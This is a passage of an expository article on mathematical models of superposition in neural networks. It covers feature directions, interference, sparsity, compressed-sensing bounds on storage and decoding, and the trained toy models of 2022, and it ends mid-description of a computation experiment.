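# Mathematical models of computation in superposition and their use in interpretability research

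## Features, directions and interference

Superposition is a way in which a neural network may carry information about more properties of its input than it has neurons. It matters to interpretability researchers, who try to work out from a trained network's internal numbers how it reaches its outputs, because it would explain why single neurons are so often hard to make sense of. Most of the early theory was about storage, meaning how many properties a layer can hold in such a way that later layers can still read them. Newer mathematical work, most of it published since 2024, is about computation in superposition, meaning how many functions of those properties a layer can compute when the functions outnumber the neurons. Researchers have explicit constructions for this and proofs of its limits. It is less clear whether the mathematics guided experiments on real networks or explained afterwards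 what researchers had already found.

### Neurons and feature directions

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Most of this theory uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a row of d neurons that take the same inputs. Their d outputs, called the layer's activations, form a vector, which is a point in d-dimensional space. A network built only from such layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

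A feature is a property of the input whose value the network may represent, such as "the text is in French". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) discusses three candidates but does not firmly commit to any. Theorists mostly avoid the problem by taking a list of m features as given and treating each as a number, often just 0 (absent) or 1 (present).

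The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that each feature has a feature direction, a vector that the network adds to the activations when the feature is present, scaled by the feature's value. The activations are then the sum f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + fₘφₘ, where the f's are the values and the φ's are the directions. The standard illustration uses word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The hypothesis requires only the step from features to activations to be linear, so the features themselves can be complicated functions of the input.

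The dot product of the activations with a second vector, called the read-off vector, estimates the feature's value. The read-off vector may or may not equal the feature direction.

If every feature had its own neuron, a researcher could read a network by labelling its neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each detect one feature, such as curves or dog heads. They also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, so it was not responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. Neurons that respond to several unrelated inputs like this are called polysemantic.

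A clue to the cause comes from a neuron in the same network that detects cars, using wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. In the next layer, the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, leaving no pure car neuron. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together, and the network uses one fewer neuron. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. The general hypothesis is that networks do it routinely because useful features outnumber dimensions (m > d). This is possible because, although a d-dimensional space holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d.

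Polysemantic neurons are only weak evidence for the superposition hypothesis, because they can occur without superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features whose directions are perpendicular to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't overlap, and rotating the axes back separates them completely. Whether two features overlap depends on the angle between their directions.

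### Three features in two dimensions

A small case, which Shi and colleagues also use, shows what overlap costs. Take two neurons and three features, with directions of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart:

φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), φ₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Any two of the directions have a dot product of −1/2. Let each direction be its own read-off vector, and let every active feature have the value 1.

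| Active features | Activations | Read-offs for features 1, 2, 3 | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, its read-off is correct and the other two are each off by −1/2. This kind of error, called interference, occurs when other active features have directions that overlap with the read-off vector of the feature being read. Here the interference is always negative, so a ReLU removes it and recovers the feature values exactly.

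When features 1 and 2 are both active, the ReLU still sets the output for feature 3 to zero, but each active feature reduces the other's output to half its true value. A cut-off at 1/4 would give the correct yes-or-no answers. When all three features are active, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

### Why sparsity helps

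Superposition works if features are sparse, meaning that at most k of the m features are active on any one input, with k far below m. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives the intuition that the total number of concepts may be enormous while any particular input needs only a few of them. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than it has entries, relies on the same condition.

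Shi and colleagues calculate the gain from storing two features in a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. Suppose each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other. A network that keeps one feature and drops the other has an expected squared error of 0.01. A network that stores both and reads them through ReLUs makes an error only when both are present, which happens once in 10,000 inputs, so its expected squared error is 0.0002. The ReLU is essential because the best linear read-off leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

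Random directions are the natural comparison for feature directions in a wide layer. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have a dot product that averages zero. Its square averages 1/d, because a unit vector's squared components sum to 1 and are equal on average across the d axes. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d, positive or negative. When one feature is read while k others are active, each of the others adds an error of about 1/√d with a random sign. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) note in *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* that these errors are uncorrelated. Their variances therefore add up to k/d, and the typical total error is √(k/d).

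With 1,000 dimensions and 10 active features, the typical error is about 0.1, small enough to tell a 0 from a 1. This estimate is the same whether there are 2,000 possible features or 100,000, as long as only 10 are active. If all 100,000 were active at once, the error would be about 10, much larger than the signal. Errors can also be larger than is typical with only 10 active features. If all ten errors had the same sign, they would add up to k/√d, about 0.32, and a guarantee that covers every input has to allow for this case.

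Results in this field are usually given as growth rates. Once the problem is large enough, a width of O(g) is at most some fixed multiple of g, a width of Ω(g) is at least some fixed multiple of g, and a width of Θ(g) is both. A tilde, as in Õ(g), or the phrase "up to logarithmic factors" means that the statement also ignores factors that are powers of the logarithm of the problem's size. These factors can be huge in practice. Shi and colleagues give the example of (log₂ m)⁸, which is about 25 billion when m, the number of features, is one million.

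All of this assumes that features are sparse. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) builds its theory on this assumption, but says that the evidence leaves open whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

### Storing a value and computing a new one

Everything so far concerns how a layer stores values that have already been computed, and whether a later layer can recover them. A network also has to compute new values, such as "car" from "wheels below AND windows above".

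For features that are 0 or 1, one neuron can compute whether wheels and windows are both present. With a weight of 1 on each input and a bias of −1, it outputs ReLU(wheels + windows − 1), which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The nonlinearity is needed here too, because any weighted sum of the two inputs plus a constant is wrong by at least 1/4 on at least one of the four input combinations.

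The neuron can also take its inputs from superposition. In the triangle above, let feature 1 be wheels, feature 2 windows and feature 3 a dog's snout. A neuron that computes ReLU(2(φ₁ + φ₂) · a − 1), where a stands for the activations, returns 1 when wheels and windows are both active and 0 on every other input with at most two active features. Three such neurons would cover all three pairs, but using one neuron per function saves no neurons. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs and would need as many neurons. Computation in superposition means computing these functions with far fewer neurons. Most of the theory uses the "universal AND" as its test case, which is the task of making the AND of every pair of features readable from one layer.

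InceptionV1's car circuit uses superposition only for storage. A dedicated neuron combines the wheels and windows, and the network then puts the result into superposition. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues (2022), small networks trained on artificial data, are also mostly about storage, although one computes absolute values with shared neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) point out in *Circuits in Superposition* that the toy model shows how to compress many variables and read them out again, but not how to compute with them while they are compressed.

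### Three senses of "linearly represented"

Proving anything about computed features requires a definition of when a feature is available to the next layer. It is not enough for the activations to be a sum of feature directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes this property from linear accessibility, which means that a linear map can recover the feature values, and shows that the first does not imply the second. Hänni and colleagues distinguish three standards of availability for a feature with values 0 and 1.

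The weakest condition is separability by a hyperplane, which requires some read-off vector to give a higher value on every input with the feature than on any input without it. The gap can be arbitrarily small.

They use ε-linear representation as their standard, which means that some read-off vector, plus an optional constant, gives a feature's value to within ε on every admissible input.

The third matches the toy models of 2022. It applies a ReLU after the read-off and requires only that the squared error, summed over features and *averaged* over inputs, stay below ε.

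In the triangle, if at most one feature is active, all three features are separable and a ReLU reads them perfectly. Yet no linear read-off gets the worst-case error below 1/6, or below 1/3 if two features may be active. A low average error can also hide large errors on rare inputs. If one input in a hundred has two active features and the others have at most one, the ReLU read-off has an average squared error of only 0.005, even though it returns both features at half strength on that one input. Shi and colleagues warn that published bounds that seem to contradict each other often just use different decoders, input distributions or error criteria.

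Hänni and colleagues reject separability because later layers may be unable to use the feature. Their example is a square of inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1, where one feature means "the first coordinate is positive" and the other "the second coordinate is positive". They state that no MLP layer makes the AND of these two features separable. This is false if taken literally, because four ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of the two coordinates, as (x₁ + x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|)/2, which is positive exactly when both coordinates are. Their underlying worry is still sound, because inputs on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together, so no layer with finite weights can return nearly 1 whenever both features are present and nearly 0 whenever they are not.

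An ε-linear representation avoids this. If r₁ and r₂ read two features to within ε, a neuron with weights r₁ + r₂ and bias −1 receives the sum of the two values minus 1, with an error of at most 2ε. A ReLU never enlarges an error, so the output is within 2ε of the true AND, and another layer can take it as input. A second layer of the same kind would double the error bound again.

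## How many features a layer can store and read back

The number of features that fit into d dimensions depends on the decoder, the computation that turns activations back into feature values. A decoder that solves an optimisation problem on every input can recover feature values from activations that don't hold enough information for a decoder that takes a single dot product per feature. Both rely on the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space, which grows exponentially with its dimension.

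### Nearly perpendicular directions

By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), for any N points and any tolerance δ, some linear map into order (log N)/δ² dimensions keeps every squared distance between two of the points within a factor of 1 ± δ. The number of dimensions needed doesn't depend on how many the points started in. Applying such a map to the m perpendicular unit vectors of an m-dimensional space, with the origin as one more point so that lengths are also nearly preserved, gives m feature directions. Because lengths and distances determine dot products, every pair of these directions has a dot product within 2δ of 0.

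Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a direct construction that shows where the exponential growth comes from. Build each direction from d coin flips, so that every coordinate is either +1/√d or −1/√d. The dot product of two such directions is the average of d random signs, and the chance that its size exceeds μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than μ is at most m²·exp(−dμ²/2). If this is below 1, a suitable set of directions must exist. That happens when

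d > 4 ln m / μ², or equivalently m < exp(dμ²/4).

Each extra dimension therefore multiplies the number of directions by a constant factor, which can be very close to 1. For overlaps of at most 0.1, the formula guarantees only 12 directions in 1,000 dimensions, fewer than the 1,000 perpendicular directions that fit anyway. In 10,000 dimensions, it guarantees about 72 billion.

Shi and colleagues quote the Welch bound, which limits how small the overlaps can be. Among m unit vectors in d dimensions, some pair has an overlap of at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))), which is close to 1/√d when m is much larger than d. For three vectors in two dimensions the bound is exactly 1/2, so no arrangement has a smaller maximum overlap than three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart.

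Small overlaps between pairs of directions also don't guarantee that a decoder can read the features. Activations are sums of directions, and even the triangle's directions cancel when all three features are active.

### Recovery by optimisation

Suppose the decoder is given all the feature directions and can perform any computation. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions and z the list of feature values, so the activations are x = Az. This gives d equations for m unknowns, which normally have infinitely many solutions. The decoder can also use the fact that at most k entries of z are nonzero.

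In principle, sparsity greatly reduces the number of dimensions a layer needs. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, note that 2k + 1 random measurements are enough to identify a list with at most k nonzero entries, because no two such lists then give the same activations. For 20 active features, 41 dimensions are enough, regardless of the total number of features.

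Finding the right list generally requires trying one set of k columns after another, and a million features have about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets of 20. The argument also assumes unlimited precision. Specifying which set is active takes about 338 bits, so if each dimension reliably carries 4 bits, even a decoder with unlimited computing power needs at least 85 dimensions.

In *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004) avoided the search. They took signals with a few spikes at unknown positions and measured only some randomly chosen frequencies. They recovered the signal exactly with high probability if the number of spikes was below a small constant times d/log m. In *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, Candes and Tao (2004) extended the method to other random measurements, and David Donoho published closely related results. The resulting theorem, as stated by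 Garg and colleagues, is that some matrix A with d of order k log(m/k) allows exact recovery of every k-sparse list.

The recovery method, basis pursuit, has two steps:

1. Consider every list z′ that would have produced the observed activations, meaning every z′ with Az′ = x.
2. Among these, pick the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, |z′₁| + … + |z′ₘ|.

Minimising the sum of absolute values favours sparse lists and avoids the search needed to minimise the number of nonzero entries, which would be the more natural choice. The sum is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. Writing each entry as a positive part minus a negative part turns the task into a linear program, which standard software solves.

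The triangle shows basis pursuit both working and failing. Because its three directions add up to zero, adding the same number t to all three feature values leaves the activations unchanged. If only feature 1 is active, the candidates are (1 + t, t, t). The sum |1 + t| + 2|t| is smallest at t = 0, so the method correctly returns (1, 0, 0). If features 1 and 2 are active, the candidates are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) and the sum of absolute values is smallest at t = −1. The method then returns (0, 0, −1), which is wrong, though sparser than the true values. A decoder that also requires feature values to be nonnegative can't use a t below zero, so it returns (1, 1, 0). This recovers both features at full strength, where the ReLU read-off gave 1/2 for each.

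The matrix A must give different activations for different k-sparse lists, or no decoder could tell them apart. If two such lists gave the same activations, their difference would be a list with at most 2k nonzero entries that A shrinks to zero. The restricted isometry property rules this out, and also prevents A from shrinking the difference close to zero. In the definition that Krahmer and Ward (2011) use, a matrix has this property if it preserves the length of every k-sparse vector to within a factor of 1 ± δ. The idea goes back to Candes and Tao (2004), who called it the uniform uncertainty principle in *Decoding by Linear Programming*. Candes proved in 2008 that exact recovery follows if δ is below √2 − 1, about 0.41, for vectors with 2k nonzero entries. Small amounts of noise in the activations then cause only small errors.

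Random matrices have the restricted isometry property with high probability, and the proof shows where the expression k log(m/k) comes from. *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices* (Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues, 2008) starts from the same kind of inequality that proves the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For one fixed vector, the chance that a random matrix distorts its length by more than δ falls exponentially with d. There are infinitely many k-sparse vectors, but for each set of k active features it is enough to check a finite grid of vectors, whose size is exponential in k. There are at most (em/k)ᵏ such sets, with e ≈ 2.718. The logarithm of the total number of vectors to check is therefore of order k log(m/k), and d has to be a multiple of this to keep the total chance of failure small.

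A vector can be approximated well even if it is not exactly sparse. In *Near Optimal Signal Recovery*, Candes and Tao allow every entry to be nonzero as long as the sizes fall off quickly, with the nth largest at most R·n^(−1/p) for some p below 1. For a network, this is a milder assumption than requiring all but k features to be exactly zero. The Euclidean error of basis pursuit is then of order R·(d/log m)^(1/2 − 1/p). A decoder that knew all the values and kept only the d/log m largest would have an error of the same order.

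### Recovery by one linear map

A linear decoder reads each feature with one fixed vector, whereas basis pursuit solves a new optimization problem for every input. Garg and colleagues bound the number of dimensions a linear decoder needs to read m features when both the feature directions and the read-off vectors are chosen optimally. They require every read-off to be within ε of the feature's true value on every input with at most k active features, with values between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, they prove that order k² log m dimensions are sufficient and order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary.

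The first half uses the nearly perpendicular directions from the coin-flip construction, with each direction serving as its own read-off vector. At most k active features interfere with any read-off, each by less than μ, so the total error is below kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the error below ε, and the earlier formula becomes d = 4k² ln m / ε². The k² appears because the overlap μ has to shrink in proportion to 1/k, and the dimension grows with the square of 1/μ.

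Proving the lower bound takes more than showing that too many directions in too few dimensions must overlap, because the read-off vectors may differ from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues give a construction in which all the feature directions nearly coincide. It uses nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ and two more, a\* and b\*. Feature i has the direction cᵢ + 3a\* and the read-off vector cᵢ + 3b\*. After scaling to length 1, any two feature directions have a dot product of about 0.9, while a feature's read-off vector and its own direction have a dot product of only about 0.1. Linear decoding still works because a\* and b\* are nearly perpendicular, so the large shared parts hardly affect the read-offs. The construction needs long vectors and a larger constant in front of k² log m. If all the vectors have length 1 and the allowed error is close to zero, each read-off vector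 must nearly equal its feature direction, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

The proof therefore collects the overlaps that cause the errors in an m × m matrix M, whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of feature i's read-off vector with feature j's direction. The diagonal entries are close to 1, because each feature must be readable when it is the only one active. The other entries in row i are the interference on feature i. The rank of M, meaning the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d.

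If 2k of the interference entries in some row were larger than ε/k in absolute value, at least k of them would have the same sign. An input with k of the corresponding features fully active would then produce an error above ε. So every row must have fewer than 2k such entries. Garg and colleagues show that this is impossible if d is too small.

The argument begins with a theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003. The n × n identity matrix has rank n. A matrix close to the identity can have a much lower rank, but not an arbitrarily low one. If its diagonal entries are 1 and all others are below η in absolute value, its rank is at least a constant times log n/(η² log(1/η)). With η of order ε/k, this bound is of order (k²/log k)·log n. If d is smaller than the bound, any set of n features contains at least one pair whose entry is η or more in absolute value.

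One large entry is harmless by itself, so a contradiction requires many in the same row. The theorem applies to every group of r = m/(4k + 1) features. In a graph that joins two features if either has a large entry in the other's column, every such group therefore contains a joined pair. By Turán's theorem, the graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 = 2km joined pairs. Each pair comes from at least one large entry, and there are m rows, so some row must have at least 2k large entries, which is the contradiction. For a million features with 20 active, the groups have about 12,300 members, the graph has at least 40 million joined pairs, and some row has at least 40 large entries.

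Garg and colleagues extend the result to neurons with a bias and an activation function, as real neurons have. They restrict the features to 0 and 1 and require only that a threshold on each read-off separate inputs with the feature from inputs without it, a standard that Hänni and colleagues reject as too weak. The lower bound still stays the same as long as k is below √m, because overlaps can add up to push an absent feature above its threshold or a present feature below it, depending on their sign. A bias only shifts the threshold, and an increasing activation function doesn't change which of two inputs is larger, so neither improves the growth rate. In large problems of this kind, the ReLU can improve only the constants, although it did improve the read-offs in the triangle. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder has the same form and the same limit.

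### What the constants do

For m = 1,000,000 and k = 20, ignoring all constants, k log(m/k) is about 216 and k² log m is about 5,500, so the linear decoder seems to need about 25 times as many dimensions as basis pursuit. The lower bound for linear decoding, calculated the same way, is about 1,450.

These figures are useful for comparing growth rates, but not for estimating layer widths. With its constant, the upper bound for linear decoding is 4k² ln m/ε². If the allowed error is just under 1/2, which is barely enough to tell a 0 from a 1, the bound is about 88,000 dimensions. For an error of 0.1 it is 2.2 million, more than the million neurons needed to give each feature its own without superposition. The construction may need far fewer dimensions than its proof guarantees, but the lower bound's constant is unspecified, so it can't be used to check this.

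For basis pursuit with random directions and m much larger than d, Donoho and Tanner derive the exact constants, which imply that recovery on every input takes about 720 dimensions. This is a slight underestimate, because their formula for this case approaches the true requirement only slowly as the problem grows.

### Every input or most inputs

Donoho and Tanner also analyze the case where recovery may fail on a vanishing fraction of inputs. The lists whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a solid, which for three features is an octahedron. A sparse list, scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1, lies on a corner, edge or face of this solid. Multiplying by A flattens the solid into d dimensions, and basis pursuit recovers the list if that corner, edge or face is still on the boundary afterward. In the triangle example, the octahedron becomes a hexagon. All six of the octahedron's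 corners stay on the boundary, so the method recovers any single feature. Only six of its twelve edges stay there, and these belong to pairs of features with opposite signs.

Keeping nearly all of these surface parts takes about 2k ln(m/d) dimensions. Keeping all of them takes about 2e·k ln(m/(d√π)) dimensions, which is larger by a factor that approaches e as m/d grows.

For linear decoding the difference is much larger. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes which k features are active and then draws all the feature directions at random. If the activations contain no other noise, all m read-offs are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

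d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ).

This grows with k instead of k². The typical error is again √(k/d). The logarithm appears because the largest of a million such errors is about five times the typical one.

| Decoder | Inputs covered | Growth rate | Dimensions without constants | Dimensions with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | most | k log(m/k) | 216 | 320 |
| Basis pursuit | every | k log(m/k) | 216 | 720 |
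| Linear | most | k log m | 276 | 3,100 |
| Linear | every | k² log m | 5,500 | 88,000 |

The table again uses a million features with 20 active. The linear rows allow errors up to 1/2, and the third row allows a 1% chance of failure. The constants for basis pursuit are asymptotically exact, while those for linear decoding come from proofs that the width is sufficient.

The second factor of k comes from the number of cases a guarantee has to cover. With one fixed set of active features, a million read-offs have to be right, and each fails with probability at most 2·exp(−dε²/(2k)). The required d is therefore proportional to k times the logarithm of the number of cases, and the logarithm of a million is about 14. A guarantee for every input also has to cover every possible set of 20 active features, and the logarithm of the number of sets is about 234. That logarithm is of order k log(m/k),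 so the required d grows with k². The restricted isometry property has to hold for just as many sets, but the chance that it fails for any one vector falls exponentially with d at a rate that doesn't depend on k.

Vompa's probability is over random choices of the directions, whereas a trained network has one fixed set of directions and many inputs. But if each set of active features fails for 1% of the random choices of directions, then a random choice fails, on average, for 1% of the sets. The sets that fail still exist, and an adversary who knew the directions could look for them.

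A bigger gap is that training doesn't place features at random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they often appear together. The overlap helps when both are present but causes problems with a phrase like "Christmas in July". In Vompa's numerical tests, with 40,000 trials per setting, a Gaussian approximation predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. But these tests also used random directions, so they support the mathematics without showing that it describes trained networks. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

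### Which decoder a network has

Each neuron in a network's next layer takes a weighted sum of the current layer's activations and applies a threshold, once per input. Basis pursuit on a million features would have to solve a linear program with a million unknowns for every input.

Some algorithms lie between the two. Iterative shrinkage-thresholding starts with a guess at the feature values and repeats three steps. It computes the activations that the guess would produce, uses their difference from the actual activations to correct the guess, and sets small values to zero. One round looks much like a network layer, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture of current language models, can carry out learned versions of the algorithm. A deep network might therefore do better than a single linear read-off. However, the standard algorithm keeps an estimate of all m features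 between rounds. A layer that stored these estimates in separate neurons would need m neurons, and superposition is supposed to make do with fewer.

A network might also do worse than the linear bounds suggest. Garg and colleagues assume the best possible read-off vectors, but *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) argues that a network's next layer may not use them. Training reduces the loss on the training data, which doesn't require accurate read-offs for rare combinations of features. The paper predicts that a network with flawed read-offs makes more mistakes when it combines features whose directions overlap.

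The next layer doesn't need to read every feature separately either. If it has about as many neurons as the layer before it, it has far fewer read-offs than there are features. Garg and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers do more than extract single features. They prove that any feature is available to a neuron that needs it, but they don't establish how many functions of those features the layer can compute.

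## The trained toy models of 2022

The storage bounds apply to well-chosen feature directions. A trained network instead gets its directions from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. Elhage and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard, trained networks small enough to inspect weight by weight and examined the resulting directions.

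### A network that compresses and rebuilds

The input is a list x of m feature values. Each value is nonzero with probability p, independently of the others, and is then a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The first step uses a matrix W to compress the m features into d activations. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The second step uses the transpose of W to estimate the input, so each feature's direction is also the vector used to read that feature. Elhage and colleagues justify reusing W partly by an intuition from compressed sensing that its columns will be nearly perpendicular.

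The loss is the sum, over all features and inputs, of each feature's squared error times its importance Iᵢ. The importance represents how much the feature would matter to a real network's task.

In the simplest experiment, a network has two dimensions in which to represent five features of decreasing importance. When all five are always present, the network represents the two most important features as perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is present on 20% of inputs, the four most important form two pairs of opposite directions, and the fifth is still dropped. At 10%, all five are stored as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, and 80 in 20, go through a similar progression, with the less important features sharing dimensions first. A network without the final ReLU keeps only the most important features, one per dimension, at every sparsity.

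The loss explains the difference. For the network without a ReLU, it is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first term rewards the network for storing a feature at full length, and the second penalises any overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions never pays under this loss.

Elhage and colleagues split the ReLU network's loss according to how many features are active. If features are very rare, inputs with one active feature account for most of the loss. When feature i is active at full strength, the second term becomes Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap now adds nothing to the loss, which favours arranging features in opposite pairs. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a positive overlap of about 0.31, and the network reduces its effect with slightly negative biases.

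### The switch to sharing

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension to see how abruptly sharing begins. Shi and colleagues use the same case to calculate the gain from sharing. The natural choices for the two weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which each drop one feature, and (1, −1), which stores both in opposite directions.

Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I ≤ 1. Dropping the second feature and always returning its average gives an expected loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). The opposite pair, without biases, makes errors only when both features are present. It then returns each value too low by the smaller of the two, which gives an expected loss of (1 + I)p²/6. For equally important features, the pair has the lower loss when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, p must be below 16%.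 The best of the three choices switches abruptly where the losses are equal, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. Their trained networks showed similar boundaries.

The change is not always this abrupt. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind found an exact solution for the case without biases. It has one region where both weights are about 0.71, so the network returns the average of the two features as its output for each, and another where the best weights change smoothly.

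### Polygons and fractions of a dimension

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the directions arranged themselves into small geometric figures. Elhage and colleagues found these by measuring the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has C = 1, and overlap with other features lowers C. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, each feature has C = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the three values add up to 2, the number of available dimensions.

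The measured shares clustered at a few values. Elhage and colleagues list 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism, a three-dimensional figure with eight corners. Opposite pairs predominated over a wide range of sparsities. Different figures occupy perpendicular subspaces, so a feature in a pentagon can interfere only with the other four, however many features the network stores.

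Real features are neither independent nor equally important. In tests with two dimensions, features that always appeared together tended to get perpendicular directions, and features that never appeared together tended to get opposite ones. When one of five features arranged in a pentagon was made about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network dropped it and arranged the other four in two pairs. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same model, notes that the solution with the lowest loss may leave some features out even if all are equally important.

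Elhage and colleagues thought the figures might be "too elegant to be true" and at least partly peculiar to their model. They expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less sure that the geometry would.

### Why sparse features share

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula for C and calls it a feature's capacity. The capacities of all features add up to at most d, so the network has to divide a limited total among them. At the lowest loss, a small increase in capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature whose capacity is strictly between 0 and 1, because otherwise moving capacity from one to another would reduce the loss further. A feature gets a whole dimension if a small increase would reduce the loss by more than this amount even at C = 1, and it gets no capacity if the increase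 would reduce the loss by less even at C = 0.

Whether features share a dimension depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose a model has one dimension for two equally important features. Splitting it between them is best if the first half of a dimension reduces a feature's loss more than the second half does, but if the second half helps more, one feature should get the whole dimension.

Scherlis and colleagues work this out for a network whose neurons square their inputs. The target is a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each of the d neurons squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds up the results. A neuron shared by two features produces (x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂. The last term is an error, but it is zero unless both features are present.

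The curvature depends on the kurtosis κ, which is the average of x⁴ for features scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is high for values that are usually zero and occasionally large. The loss formula of Scherlis and colleagues implies that a share C gives a feature the fraction

(κ − 1)C / ((κ − 3)C + 2)

of the benefit of a whole dimension, if the length of its direction is chosen optimally. Take features whose values, when present, are spread evenly between −a and a. If they are always present, κ is 1.8 and half a dimension gives only 29% of the benefit. If they are present on 1% of inputs, κ is 180 and half a dimension gives 99%. The curve is straight at κ = 3, which these features reach when they are present 60% of the time. At or below this value, sharing never reduces the loss.

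Scherlis and colleagues also found that all the features that share capacity in their networks belong to one large, less ordered block rather than to small polygons. The polygons therefore depend on the details of the model, but in both models some features get a whole dimension, some share one and some get none.

These neurons compute squares but don't have to make each square available separately. The network outputs only the weighted sum, so the next layer could not recover x₁² or x₂² from it.

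### What the paper took from compressed sensing

Elhage and colleagues cite compressed sensing at the start of the paper as a reason to think superposition is possible, but they discuss the theory itself only in the related work section and an appendix. They argue that the toy decoder, a linear map followed by a ReLU, is weaker than the decoders used in compressed sensing, so any width too small for those decoders is also too small for the toy network.

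The bound they borrow is d = Ω(k log(m/k)). In the toy data, the number of active features k is about pm, which gives

d = Ω(m · p · log(1/p)).

For a fixed p, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to d, not exponentially. When features are rarer, more of them can fit per dimension. Ignoring the unknown constant, the limit is about 22 per dimension at p = 1% and 145 at p = 0.1%.

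The proof in the appendix turns the toy network into a compressed sensing algorithm, so that a known lower bound for such algorithms applies. This algorithm runs the toy decoder, keeps the k largest outputs and adjusts their values until they reproduce the activations. The proof assumes that the network always recovers the input with a small error and that W has the restricted isometry property. Opposite pairs violate both assumptions when k is 2 or more, because two opposite directions cancel when their features are equally active. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover opposite pairs, the arrangement that the trained networks tended to learn.

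Elhage and colleagues used the bound only to interpret their results. It is an upper bound with an unspecified constant, and they didn't compare it with the number of features their networks learned. But they found that doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of learned features, which agrees with the bound's linear growth. They also noticed that compressed sensing has sharp phase changes, but could not connect these to the ones in their networks.

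### Absolute values with shared neurons

In the storage experiments so far, the layer that holds the compressed features is linear. Elhage and colleagues also tried adding a ReLU there, but it did not help the network. If the layer had biases, training made them positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. To study computation, they needed a task that requires the nonlinearity.

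They chose the absolute value. The features now range from −1 to 1 when present, and the network computes

h = ReLU(W₁x), y = ReLU(W₂h + b),

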